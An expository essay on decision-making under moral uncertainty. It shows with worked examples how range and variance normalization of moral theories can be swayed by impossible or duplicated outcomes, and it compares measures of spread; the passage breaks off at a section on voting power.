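# Can Outcomes That Cannot Happen Distort How Uncertain Moral Theories or Values Are Combined?

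## Combining moral theories when you do not know which is right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than facts. A government considering a carbon tax might know exactly what the tax would do: people alive today would be somewhat poorer, and people in the future would suffer less from climate change. It could still be unsure how much the interests of future people count against those of present people. This example comes from *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), one of the few books on how to make decisions under moral uncertainty.

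Catholic theologians argued over this question in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

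A popular way to choose between options when unsure which moral theory is right is adapted from the theory of risky choice. It is to score each option by every theory one takes seriously, weight the scores by how probable each theory is, and add them up. But scores from different moral theories don't come in a common unit. The usual ways of giving them one rescale each theory's scores to fit a list of options or outcomes. This list can include things that could never happen, which raises the question of whether they can distort the choice among real possibilities.

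### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

Here, a theory is a moral theory, or any other candidate utility function, that assigns numerical values to outcomes or options. An outcome is what happens. An option is something a person can choose now, and the menu is the set of options available in a given decision. A policy is a plan that includes a choice for every situation that might come up.

The standard way to value an option with several possible outcomes is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results, which gives the option's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. One gives a partial cure, worth 90. Of the other two, one gives a perfect cure, worth 100, and one kills the patient, worth −100, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The safe drug has an expected utility of 90,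 and each of the others has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. The doctor should give the safe drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

The proposal for moral uncertainty is to do the same thing one level up. A credence is the probability that the decision-maker gives to a theory being the right one, a number between 0 and 1, and the credences in all the rival theories sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a theory. If the credences are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the theories' values are u₁, u₂ and so on, then the expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

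EC(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

and the rule is to choose the option for which this sum is largest.

The rule's main attraction is that it accounts for how much is at stake. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor, Susan, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Treatment A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, and treatment C is the reverse. Treatment B is slightly wrong either way. If, for illustration, a permissible option scores 0, a slightly wrong one −1 and an extremely wrong one −100, then A and C each have an expected score of −50, and B has −1. So under the rule Susan should choose B, although she is certain that it is wrong.

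The simplest rival rule, My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one finds most probable. It would never recommend B, but its recommendations depend on how finely one divides theories. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of ninety-eight slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under My Favorite Theory, this person should act as a utilitarian even when all ninety-eight other theories favor a different act. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject all rules of this kind. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on which ones they believe.

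Those who do want to weigh theories against each other mostly use some form of expected choiceworthiness, an average weighted by credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, computes this average after adjusting the credences to the circumstances of the decision. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule for theories whose values form an interval scale, on which it makes sense to say that one difference is twice as large as another. Their defense also assumes that these differences are comparable from one theory to the next, which is where the difficulty starts.

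### Why the unit decides the result

Utilities, like temperatures, are measured on an interval scale, so their zero and unit are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, and neither is more correct. Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent who values no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. A 50% chance of chocolate is worth 4, vanilla for certain is worth 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate is worth 5.6. Doubling all the values makes the three prospects worth 8, 10 and 11.2, while adding 5 to the original values makes them worth 9, 10 and 10.6. The order stays the same, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices which set of numbers is the true one. In general, if u represents a theory, so does ku + c for any positive k and any constant c.

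For a single theory this is of no consequence. When several theories go into one sum, the constant remains harmless, because it adds the same amount to every option. The multiple does not. Comparing two options a and b gives

EC(a) − EC(b) = p₁k₁[u₁(a) − u₁(b)] + p₂k₂[u₂(a) − u₂(b)] + …

The constants cancel but the multiples remain, and each affects the comparison exactly as a credence does. If two theories rank a and b in opposite orders, a large enough k₁ produces the first theory's ranking and a large enough k₂ produces the second's, whatever the credences are (provided neither is zero).

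Average and total utilitarianism show how bad this can get. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the mean wellbeing of the people in them, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Consider halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, in a world of eight billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. The average falls by 0.5 and the total rises by eight billion. Weighing the loss against the gain requires a common scale. It seems natural to treat the theories as agreeing about a world with only one person, since the average and the total are the same number there. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that total utilitarianism then determines almost every real decision about population. In the example above, a credence of one in ten billion in the total view is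 enough to favour the larger population. But one could equally treat the theories as agreeing about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Every difference in the total then shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, so the gain of eight billion becomes negligible and average utilitarianism determines practically every decision.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes a worse case, an "exponential" utilitarianism that multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. For an option that creates ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than three thousand digits, so almost any credence in this theory, however tiny, would be enough to decide the choice.

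A case on which the theories agree sometimes gives the right multiple for comparing their units, but not always. Someone who is sure that welfare has value, and unsure only whether beauty has value too, can reasonably count a unit of welfare the same on both views. MacAskill and colleagues give an example where the method fails. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two similar people is exactly twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate derived from this agreement depends on the people's ages. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and suppose that prioritarian value is the square root of years lived. If both people are sixteen, saving the second one adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are sixty-four, saving the second one adds √73 −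 √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and again 9 on the utilitarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen utilitarian units.

### Range and variance normalization

Normalization means rescaling each theory's values so that they can be added to those of other theories. The statistical methods do this by dividing a theory's values by how spread out they are over some list of options or outcomes.

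Range normalization takes the spread to be the gap between the best and the worst entry on the list. The value of an entry x becomes

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

so that for every theory the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1. Economists know this as the zero-one rule, other writers call it min-max, and Lockhart proposed it for moral theories as a principle of equity among them.

Variance normalization uses every entry on the list, and so it needs a measure: a set of weights m(y), summing to 1, that say how much each entry y counts. The mean is μ = Σ m(y)u(y), the variance is σ² = Σ m(y)(u(y) − μ)², and the value of x becomes

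(u(x) − μ) / σ

which gives every theory a variance of 1. Statisticians use the same formula, under the name of z-scores, to compare quantities that have no common unit. Both methods leave out a theory on which all entries are equally good. Its spread is zero, one cannot divide by zero, and since such a theory favours no option its scale does not matter.

Subtracting the minimum or the mean only shifts the constant. All the work is in the division, and one number per theory sums it up, the effective weight: a theory's credence divided by the spread used to normalize it. Writing s for the spread, the weight is w = p/s, and the comparison between two options becomes

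EC(a) − EC(b) = w₁[u₁(a) − u₁(b)] + w₂[u₂(a) − u₂(b)] + …

A theory can therefore lose influence in two ways. Its credence can go down, or its spread can go up.

The following example uses values from MacAskill and colleagues, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. The last three columns show the credence-weighted sum without rescaling, after range normalization, and after variance normalization with equal weights on the three options.

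| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Raw sum | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

C scores highest on the raw numbers, but only because the second theory happens to be written in larger units. Normalizing by the ranges, which are 10 and 100, gives effective weights of 0.05 and 0.005. Normalizing by the standard deviations, which are about 4.5 and 45, gives about 0.11 and 0.011. Either way, a point on the first theory's scale counts ten times as much as a point on the second's, and B, which is nearly the best option on both theories, wins easily.

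The two methods agree exactly here because the second theory's values are the first theory's in reverse order and ten times as large. If the second theory's value for B is lowered from 90 to 50, the methods differ slightly. The range is still 100, but the standard deviation falls to about 41, which raises the second theory's effective weight under variance normalization by a tenth. C then moves ahead of A under variance normalization, while A and C stay tied under range normalization. B remains the best option under both methods.

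### What a normalization claims to do

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve, and what counts as a distortion depends a good deal on which purpose it serves.

On one reading, there is a fact about how much is at stake on one theory relative to another, and the method is a way of finding it. The scale should then be the same in every decision, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue, and it is hard to see how adding an entry to somebody's list could change this fact.

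A normalization might instead give the theories fair influence, however their stakes truly compare, so that improbable theories with enormous stakes do not determine every choice. Suppose a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the benefit is as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life counts the same on both views, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, and the person may not lie even to save billions. Someone who finds this perverse may want to rescale the two views before adding them up, while admitting that the rescaled numbers do not match the real stakes.

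Or there may be no fact about how the theories compare, and the normalization only puts them on a scale that makes a decision possible.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has objected that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that if little is at stake on a theory, the numbers should reflect that. The objection has force against the idea that giving theories equal say reveals how they truly compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report disagreeing among themselves about whether it does. The objection has less force if the aim is to limit fanatical theories or to manage without a fact about how theories compare. But both of those aims concern influence over decisions, so the list of outcomes needs to be chosen with care. If most of a theory's spread comes from outcomes that nobody can bring about, dividing by that spread leaves the theory with little influence over the choices people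 do face, which does not seem like an equal say.

### The same problem between people

Economists faced this problem long before moral philosophers did, because a person's utility function also has an arbitrary unit. Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine whether getting coffee instead of tea matters more to Alice than getting beer instead of vodka matters to Bob. The mathematics is the same when theories replace people and choiceworthiness replaces utility. The one formal difference is that a planner normally weights people equally, whereas we weight theories by our credence in them. Results from welfare economics and voting theory therefore carry over with little change.

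A utilitarian planner needs what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a unit comparison, a statement that one person's gain from some change is λ times another person's gain from some other change. Multiplying everyone's utility numbers by ten preserves these ratios, but multiplying only one person's changes them. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure both people's units. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for one, such as a good of which an extra unit adds the same amount to everyone's utility. But several common units may exist, and each generally produces a different ranking of what is best for society, so the planner still needs a further economic or ethical reason to pick one.

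Normalizing also has a practical motive. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that it prevents people from outweighing others by reporting very high utilities. It is just as useful for moral theories, because whoever assigns a theory's utilities could inflate them in the same way.

The central result is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk and society respects unanimous preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) add axioms to determine them and derive range normalization, which sets each person's utility at 0 for their worst alternative and 1 for their best. They derive two versions, one using the worst and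 best alternatives on the menu and the other using the worst and best of all alternatives possible in the setting, including those not on offer.

The choice between such lists matters. Peitler and Schlag discuss an earlier model by the economist Yves Sprumont that takes the set of relevant outcomes as given. They warn that unless something restricts that set, a planner could justify almost any decision by handpicking the outcomes in it.

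## How an impossible outcome can change the decision

A planner who handpicks outcomes does not have to stick to ones that can happen. A commenter on one of Stuart Armstrong's posts about normalization turned this into an objection. Suppose a model lists every outcome that could realistically come about. Now add some impossible ones, which are extremely good or extremely bad on theory 2 and close to neutral on theory 1. Theory 2's values are now more spread out, so normalization shrinks them, and theory 1 gains influence over decisions that have nothing to do with the additions. The commenter's intuition was that taking an impossible outcome out of a model should make hardly any difference, and that a rule need not treat all outcomes as interchangeable when only some are achievable. (The same commenter acknowledged a counter-argument: someone who doesn't yet know what is possible may want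 a rule that stays the same whatever they find out.)

The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar complaint in 1951. He called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" because the ranking it produces can change when someone adds or removes a dominated alternative, meaning one that everyone ranks below the same other alternative (as cited in Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024, *Quantifying Inefficiency*).

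### One extreme outcome

The simplest case has two theories and two possible outcomes. Say a city's mayor can use a bequest to build either a concert hall (A) or an animal shelter (B). Theory 1 counts only people's interests, and on this theory A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Theory 2 gives great weight to animals, and on this theory A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The mayor has a credence of 0.4 in theory 1 and 0.6 in theory 2.

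With only A and B on the list, both theories have a range of 1, so range normalization doesn't change the numbers. A scores 0.4, B scores 0.6, and the city builds the shelter.

Now an adviser adds an outcome X, in which the city builds a smaller concert hall while vast herds of animals suffer on Mars. There are no animals on Mars, and the city could not put any there. X is worth 0.5 on theory 1, because of the smaller hall, and −9 on theory 2.

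Theory 1's range is still 1, since 0.5 lies between the values it already had. Theory 2's range is now 1 − (−9) = 10, so its gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The scores become

A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94

B: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

X: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.20

and the city builds the concert hall. The mayor's credences are the same as before, and so is what each theory implies about halls and shelters. X isn't even a serious contender. A is better than X on both theories, so X would lose to A even if it could happen, which makes it a dominated alternative of the kind Arrow had in mind.

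X can also change the decision if it is good. If it were worth 10 on theory 2 instead of −9, the range would again be 10, and A would beat B with a score of 0.4 to 0.06. X would score highest of the three, but nobody can choose it.

It doesn't take an outcome as extreme as this to reverse the decision. If r is theory 2's range, theory 1 favours A by 0.4 and theory 2 favours B by 0.6/r, so A wins as soon as r exceeds 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An X worth −0.6 on theory 2 would be enough. More generally, let d₁ be the gap by which theory 1 favours A and d₂ the gap by which theory 2 favours B. With credences p₁ and p₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, A beats B when

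s₂ / s₁ > p₂d₂ / p₁d₁

A high credence in theory 2 raises this threshold. At a credence of 0.99, theory 2's range would have to exceed 99, which requires an X worth less than −98. Since X is imaginary, the adviser can give it a value of −1,000 as easily as −1. This fails only if theory 2's values have upper and lower limits that prevent any outcome, possible or not, from being extreme enough.

Effective weights are always positive, so an option that is better on both theories wins whatever else is on the list. X has no effect on the choice if it stretches both theories' ranges equally. If X were worth −9 on theory 1 as well, both ranges would be 10 and B would win again. A supporter of the shelter could answer the adviser by adding an impossible outcome Y, worth −9 on theory 1 and 0.5 on theory 2. Both ranges would then be 10 and B would win, but the adviser could reverse the choice again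 by adding an outcome worse than X.

Variance normalization gives the same reversal. With only A and B on the list, weighted equally, each theory has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by it turns each gap of 1 into a gap of 2, and after weighting by credence, B wins by 1.2 to 0.8. Adding X, with all three outcomes weighted equally, changes the standard deviations to about 0.41 and 4.5. The gap between A and B is then about 2.45 on theory 1 and 0.22 on theory 2, and A wins easily. Theory 1's gap grows because X is at that theory's mean, which reduces its variance. In this example, A wins under variance normalization once X is worth less than about −0.47 on theory 2, a slightly less extreme threshold than range normalization's −0.5.

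### Several mild outcomes

Keeping extreme outcomes off the list would solve the problem here for range normalization, because an added outcome whose value lies between those of A and B on both theories doesn't change either range. It would not solve the problem for variance normalization.

Suppose the adviser leaves out X and adds four other impossible outcomes. All four have the smaller concert hall and are worth 0.5 on theory 1. They differ in how well some Martian animals are doing, so two are worth 0 on theory 2 and two are worth 1. On each theory, none of the four is better than both A and B or worse than both.

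Theory 2 now has three outcomes worth 0 and three worth 1, so its standard deviation is still 0.5. Theory 1 has one outcome worth 1, one worth 0 and four in the middle, which lowers its standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.29. Theory 1's normalized gap between A and B therefore rises from 2 to about 3.46, and A wins.

The table gives each theory's credence multiplied by its normalized gap between A and B. The larger number decides the choice.

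| Outcomes on the list | Method | Theory 1, for A | Theory 2, for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Range | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| A, B and X | Range | 0.40 | 0.06 | A |
| A, B and four mild outcomes | Range | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| A and B | Variance | 0.80 | 1.20 | B |
| A, B and X | Variance | 0.98 | 0.13 | A |
| A, B and four mild outcomes | Variance | 1.39 | 1.20 | A |

Here the adviser adds many mild outcomes rather than extreme ones. With only two mild outcomes, one worth 0 and one worth 1 on theory 2, B would stay ahead by 1.20 to 1.13. With ninety-eight, split equally between 0 and 1, A would win by about 5.7 to 1.2. Theory 1's gap grows with the square root of the length of the list, so adding more outcomes can widen it without limit.

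Including impossible outcomes can make range and variance normalization distort a theory's weight in opposite directions. Adding an outcome can never reduce a theory's range, so under range normalization it can only lower the theory's effective weight or leave it unchanged. Under variance normalization it can also raise the weight, possibly by a great deal if the theory assigns similar values to all the impossible outcomes.

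### Why an outcome might be unreachable

An outcome is unreachable if no available policy can bring it about. An outcome can be unreachable for three reasons, and some are better grounds than others for keeping it on the list.

Some outcomes were never possible, such as the suffering herds on Mars or a working perpetual-motion machine. It is hard to see why these should affect a choice between a concert hall and a shelter. But people don't always know which outcomes are impossible. Someone who has never studied physics may think it reasonable to include a perpetual-motion machine in a model.

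Other outcomes were once possible but no longer are. If the city sold its riverside land last year, it could have built a shelter there before the sale but can't now. A method that drops such outcomes will change the scale as events unfold. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* raises this problem for a measure based on the decision-maker's current credences about options. The measure would change as she makes decisions and learns about the world, and so would the exchange rate between theories. The paper instead proposes using her fundamental prior, the credences she starts from before any evidence, because these stay fixed. But then the riverside shelter keeps its weight after the sale, and the perpetual-motion machine might keep its weight too if her starting credences did not exclude it.

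Some outcomes could well happen, but no available policy changes how likely they are. For example, an asteroid might destroy the city next century whether or not the city builds a concert hall, and this might be far worse on one theory than on another. Whether the asteroid affects the scale depends on whether the list contains policies or outcomes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses policies, on the grounds that these are what an agent really controls, and gives each policy its expected utility. Suppose the asteroid has a 1% chance of striking whatever the city does, and that what the city built makes no difference if it strikes. Then the asteroid adds the same amount to every policy's expected utility, and every gap between policies shrinks by 1% on every theory, so the relative weights of the theories do not change. If the list contains outcomes instead, the asteroid counts in full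 despite its low probability, and it can reverse the decision in the same way as X.

This distinction came up in the discussion below that post. One participant worried that range normalization makes behaviour depend on extremely remote counterfactuals and gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing bad matters much. Someone replied that the range covers the expected utilities of policies, not everything that could happen, which makes the method "a bit less stupid". The reply seems right about outcomes beyond anyone's control, but it doesn't fully answer the worry, because the city could spend the bequest on poisoning every stray dog. No mayor would consider this, but it is an available policy, and on theory 2 it might be bad enough to widen the range as X does.

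### Rigging is different from misreporting

Rigging means changing the decision between reachable options by adding or removing outcomes that cannot happen. It is easy to confuse with misreporting, which means giving false values for a theory.

Voting theorists keep the two apart. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studies elections in which voters score each candidate and the system stretches every ballot by range normalization. In strategic voting, a voter fills in a ballot that does not match their real preferences. In electoral control, the organiser changes the structure of the election, for instance by adding or removing candidates. One of Menton's examples has fifteen voters and scores from 0 to 2:

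| Candidate | Seven voters | Four voters | Another four voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Candidate a wins with 14 points, ahead of b with 12 and c with 8. If the organiser removes c, b becomes the favourite of the four voters in the last column. The system rescales their score for b from 1 to 2, and b wins with 16 points, even though all fifteen voters have been honest.

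MacAskill and colleagues see no need to worry about misreporting under moral uncertainty, because theories are not agents and cannot conceal anything. The decision-maker knows what each theory implies, and if she pretends otherwise she deceives only herself. This seems right for one person thinking alone, but a decision can be rigged without any misreporting. In the bequest example every number is accurate, including the −9, and the shelter loses because theory 2 is reported accurately. If a supporter of the shelter falsely claimed that X was worth 0.5 on theory 2, B would win again.

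The argument also assumes that the person who supplies the numbers is the person who decides. An adviser who prepares a model for a mayor can mislead the mayor, and is less likely to be caught manipulating the list of outcomes than misstating their values. A critic can check a claimed value against what the theory implies, but will find it much harder to show that an outcome does not belong on the list, since neither theory settles what should be on it.

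Menton finds it somewhat reassuring that this kind of manipulation is hard to compute. Under normalized range voting, working out which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard, so there is very unlikely to be an efficient method that works for every election. This gives little reassurance about moral theories. Menton's organiser must pick new candidates from a fixed set and may face a great many voters, whereas the adviser can make up any outcome and has only two theories to deal with. The adviser can therefore calculate the threshold of 1.5 in one line of arithmetic.

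Without the stretching, the adviser could not change the decision by adding an impossible outcome. In ordinary range voting, adding a candidate never turns a loser into the winner, because the other candidates' points stay the same. Impossible outcomes don't distort a raw sum of theories' values for the same reason, but the sum requires a common unit from the start.

### The same effect by accident

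Nobody can list every possible action or policy. One participant in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that methods that require such a list are often either impractical or open to exploitation by whoever writes it. Someone has to choose which options to include, and an honest choice can change the result as much as a rigged one.

An analyst might, for completeness, attach a standard set of catastrophes to every model, whether or not a city council could cause any of them. This in effect adds X. Another analyst might notice that animals matter on theory 2 and describe their circumstances in detail. This adds outcomes to the list that differ on theory 2 but not on theory 1, like the four mild outcomes. Under variance normalization, these additions can reduce theory 2's influence, even though the analyst made them to treat it fairly.

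Even listing one option as two can change the decision. MacAskill and colleagues describe four options worth 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both theories have a variance of 54. Suppose the modeller then separately lists two ways of carrying out the fourth option, with no morally relevant difference between them. The variance rises to 59.2 for the first theory and 66.2 for the second, so the second theory loses influence relative to the first. With credences of 0.39 in the first theory and 0.61 in the second, the fourth option wins narrowly before the split, and the first option wins narrowly after it.

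Range normalization does not have this problem, because a duplicate cannot change the best or the worst value. It is the only one of the five methods compared in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a follow-up to Armstrong's post, that ignores exact copies. For variance normalization, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a measure that divides an option's weight among its versions, so that two ways of doing something together count as much as one. This works for copies, since their weight should clearly come from the option they copy. The Martian outcomes are not copies of anything, so someone still has to decide how much weight, if any, to give them.

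## Choosing how to measure the spread of a theory's values

The mayor's adviser gets the concert hall built by changing how spread out the theories' values are. A better measure of spread might prevent this. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six measures and tentatively concludes that variance is the best. But its arguments concern fairness between theories, and a measure that is fair in this sense can still be easy to manipulate.

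### Six measures

The symbols in the table are the same as before, and med is the median.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | The best entry with the worst |
| Max-mean | max u − μ | The best entry with the average |
| Mean-min | μ − min u | The average with the worst entry |
| Standard deviation (variance normalization) | √[Σ m(y)(u(y) − μ)²] | Each entry with the average, counting large gaps extra |
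| Mean absolute difference (MD) | ΣΣ m(y)m(z) ∣u(y) − u(z)∣ | Each entry with every other |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median (MADAM) | Σ m(y) ∣u(y) − med∣ | Each entry with the median |

Max-mean and mean-min normalization were first suggested in criticisms of range normalization. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that range normalization was only one of several schemes that look equally fair. Another was to give the worst alternative 0 and make the utilities add up to 1. With n alternatives, the mean is then always 1/n, so this amounts to mean-min normalization. Sepielli made the same complaint about Lockhart's proposal, and asked why we shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the maximum instead.

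Peitler and Schlag list six earlier derivations of range normalization from axioms, published between 1998 and 2024. But Dhillon and Mertens's 1999 derivation, for example, assumes a fixed set of alternatives, as Gonczarowski and Segev note. It therefore doesn't show which alternatives the set should contain.

Armstrong's *normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of the measures as what a theory's supporter would pay, in units of the theory's own utility, for some change. The range is what the supporter would pay to take over a decision from a nemesis who wants the worst possible result. Max-mean is what they would pay to take over from someone who chooses at random, and mean-min is what they would pay to replace the nemesis with the random chooser. MD is what they would pay, on average, to swap the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance does not fit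 this interpretation because it depends on the squares of utilities.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong favoured max-mean. An agent with a single utility function has the job of moving the world from what a random policy would produce to what the best policy would produce, and max-mean measures this distance. It is also the most utility that an agent ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it, since it could otherwise only choose at random. Max-mean does not depend on the worst policy, whereas range normalization does. Armstrong suspected that including the worst policy makes extortion possible. For instance, a credible threat to do something terrible according to one theory would widen that theory's range and so reduce its influence.

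In *best utility normalisation method to date* (September 2019), Armstrong questioned the random policy. It isn't clear what "random" means. If an agent acts by typing commands, random typing will produce short commands more often than long ones. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, they might count as twenty-one equal possibilities or as two. Worse, a random policy includes options that aren't sensible under any theory being considered. Armstrong therefore replaced it with a baseline that follows the best policy of a randomly chosen theory.

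### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sen and Sepielli that nobody had given a good reason to prefer range to other measures. They propose to judge measures by a principle of equal say, which holds that equally probable theories should have equal influence over what the decision-maker does, across a wide variety of decisions. Lockhart had similarly defended range normalization as fair competition among theories. He compared this to a democracy, which counts every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels.

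Sepielli's objection that fairness is owed to people, not theories, counts against this way of putting it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that where there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes in general. Equal say can also be defended without mentioning fairness, on the grounds that a decision rule should not regularly recommend acts that are terrible according to a theory the decision-maker is very confident in, whichever theory that is. Sepielli's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because it aims to protect the decision-maker, who is a person.

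Max-mean does poorly by this standard. With a hundred equally weighted options, two theories can be mirror images: a top-heavy theory on which ninety-nine options are worth 0 and one is worth −100, and a bottom-heavy theory on which ninety-nine are worth 0 and one is worth 100. Their means are −1 and 1, so the maximum exceeds the mean by 1 on the top-heavy theory and by 99 on the bottom-heavy one. After normalization, a point on the top-heavy theory counts ninety-nine times as much as a point on the bottom-heavy one. Mean-min gives the opposite result, and the other four measures treat the two theories alike.

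Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject max-mean and mean-min because they see no reason to treat rare extreme goods differently from rare extreme evils. Armstrong's worry about extortion may be such a reason, because people make threats with bad outcomes. It would favour max-mean, but it wouldn't show that max-mean gives the two theories equal influence.

Their example against range normalization involves Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Sophie can save her family, say four people, by lying to a murderer at the door. On the absolutist theory, lying is as bad as anything can be, so it counts as a loss of 1 after range normalization. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is twenty billion lives,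 and saving four counts as a gain of 4 divided by twenty billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. After weighting by credence, the case against lying is about fifty million times as strong as the case for it. With range normalization, Sophie should not lie even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

The problem arises because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, so everyday choices span its whole range but only a tiny fraction of utilitarianism's. Compared with range normalization, variance, MD and MADAM all shrink the gap between the two levels when a theory has many options at each.

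Whether this helps Sophie depends on the weights. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Its standard deviation is then 0.5, so lying is 2 units worse than not lying after variance normalization, and 0.02 units worse after weighting by credence. The utilitarian case for lying outweighs this only if utilitarianism has a standard deviation below 198 lives. Outcomes that create or ruin ten billion lives will push it above that unless their combined weight is less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under MADAM the limit is less strict, at about 2 × 10⁻⁸. So variance normalization permits the lie only if the extreme outcomes that caused the trouble under range normalization have almost no weight.

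The case may also be less damaging to range normalization than it looks, because Sophie can't create or ruin ten billion lives. If the list contains only lying and not lying, both theories have a range of 1, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. If she could also do something as bad as killing a hundred people, the utilitarian range would be 104 lives and lying would still win, by about 0.04 to 0.01. The absurd advice comes from listing outcomes far beyond her reach. The objection still applies to a head of state who could affect billions of lives.

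Variance and MD give very similar results, while MADAM gives less weight than either to theories with two levels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuitions about how to rank the three measures. They accept that cases can't settle the matter and turn to two formal arguments.

### Distance from an indifferent theory

A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any decision, however much credence one gives it. The geometric argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of this kind.

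When there are two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with its value for A on the horizontal axis and its value for B on the vertical axis. Theories that are indifferent between A and B lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. A theory that gives A −4 and B 1 is about 3.54 from this line, and one that gives A 3 and B 4 is about 0.71 from it. Giving the two theories equal say means shrinking the first or stretching the second until these distances match. Dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, makes the distances equal.

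The same holds for n options, which need n axes. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean value μ, because the mean is the number that minimizes the sum of squared gaps. The distance to it is

√[Σ(u(y) − μ)²] = √n × σ

Since n is the same for every theory, equal distances require equal standard deviations.

This assumes straight-line (Euclidean) distance. One could instead add up the gaps between the two theories on each option, or take only the largest gap. In the bequest example with X on the list, Theory 2 has values of 0, 1 and −9. Its distance from indifference under each measure is as follows.

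| Distance | Value given to every option by the nearest indifferent theory | Distance from theory 2 | Equivalent measure of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −2.67 (the mean) | 7.79 | √3 × the standard deviation |
| Sum of gaps | 0 (the median) | 10 | 3 × MADAM |
| Largest gap | −4 (the midpoint) | 5 | Half the range |

The argument therefore supports variance, MADAM or range, depending on how one measures distance. The three corresponding distances belong to an infinite family, none of which yields max-mean or mean-min. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues lean towards Euclidean distance because it is the only one in the family that treats all directions alike, but they concede that it is not obviously correct and that the choice may be a matter of mathematical taste. A moral reason for the preference is hard to find, because rotating the space mixes the values of different options, and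 it's unclear why a rotation should preserve a theory's say.

The argument also doesn't settle how many axes there should be. In the bequest example, both theories are initially 0.71 from the diagonal. Adding X creates a third axis, and theory 2 moves so far along it that its distance rises to 7.79, while theory 1's stays at 0.71. All these distances are correct, but they don't show whether an impossible outcome should have an axis.

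### Voting power

The other argument borrows from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the election, assuming all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply this idea by asking what difference a very small amount of extra credence in a theory would make.

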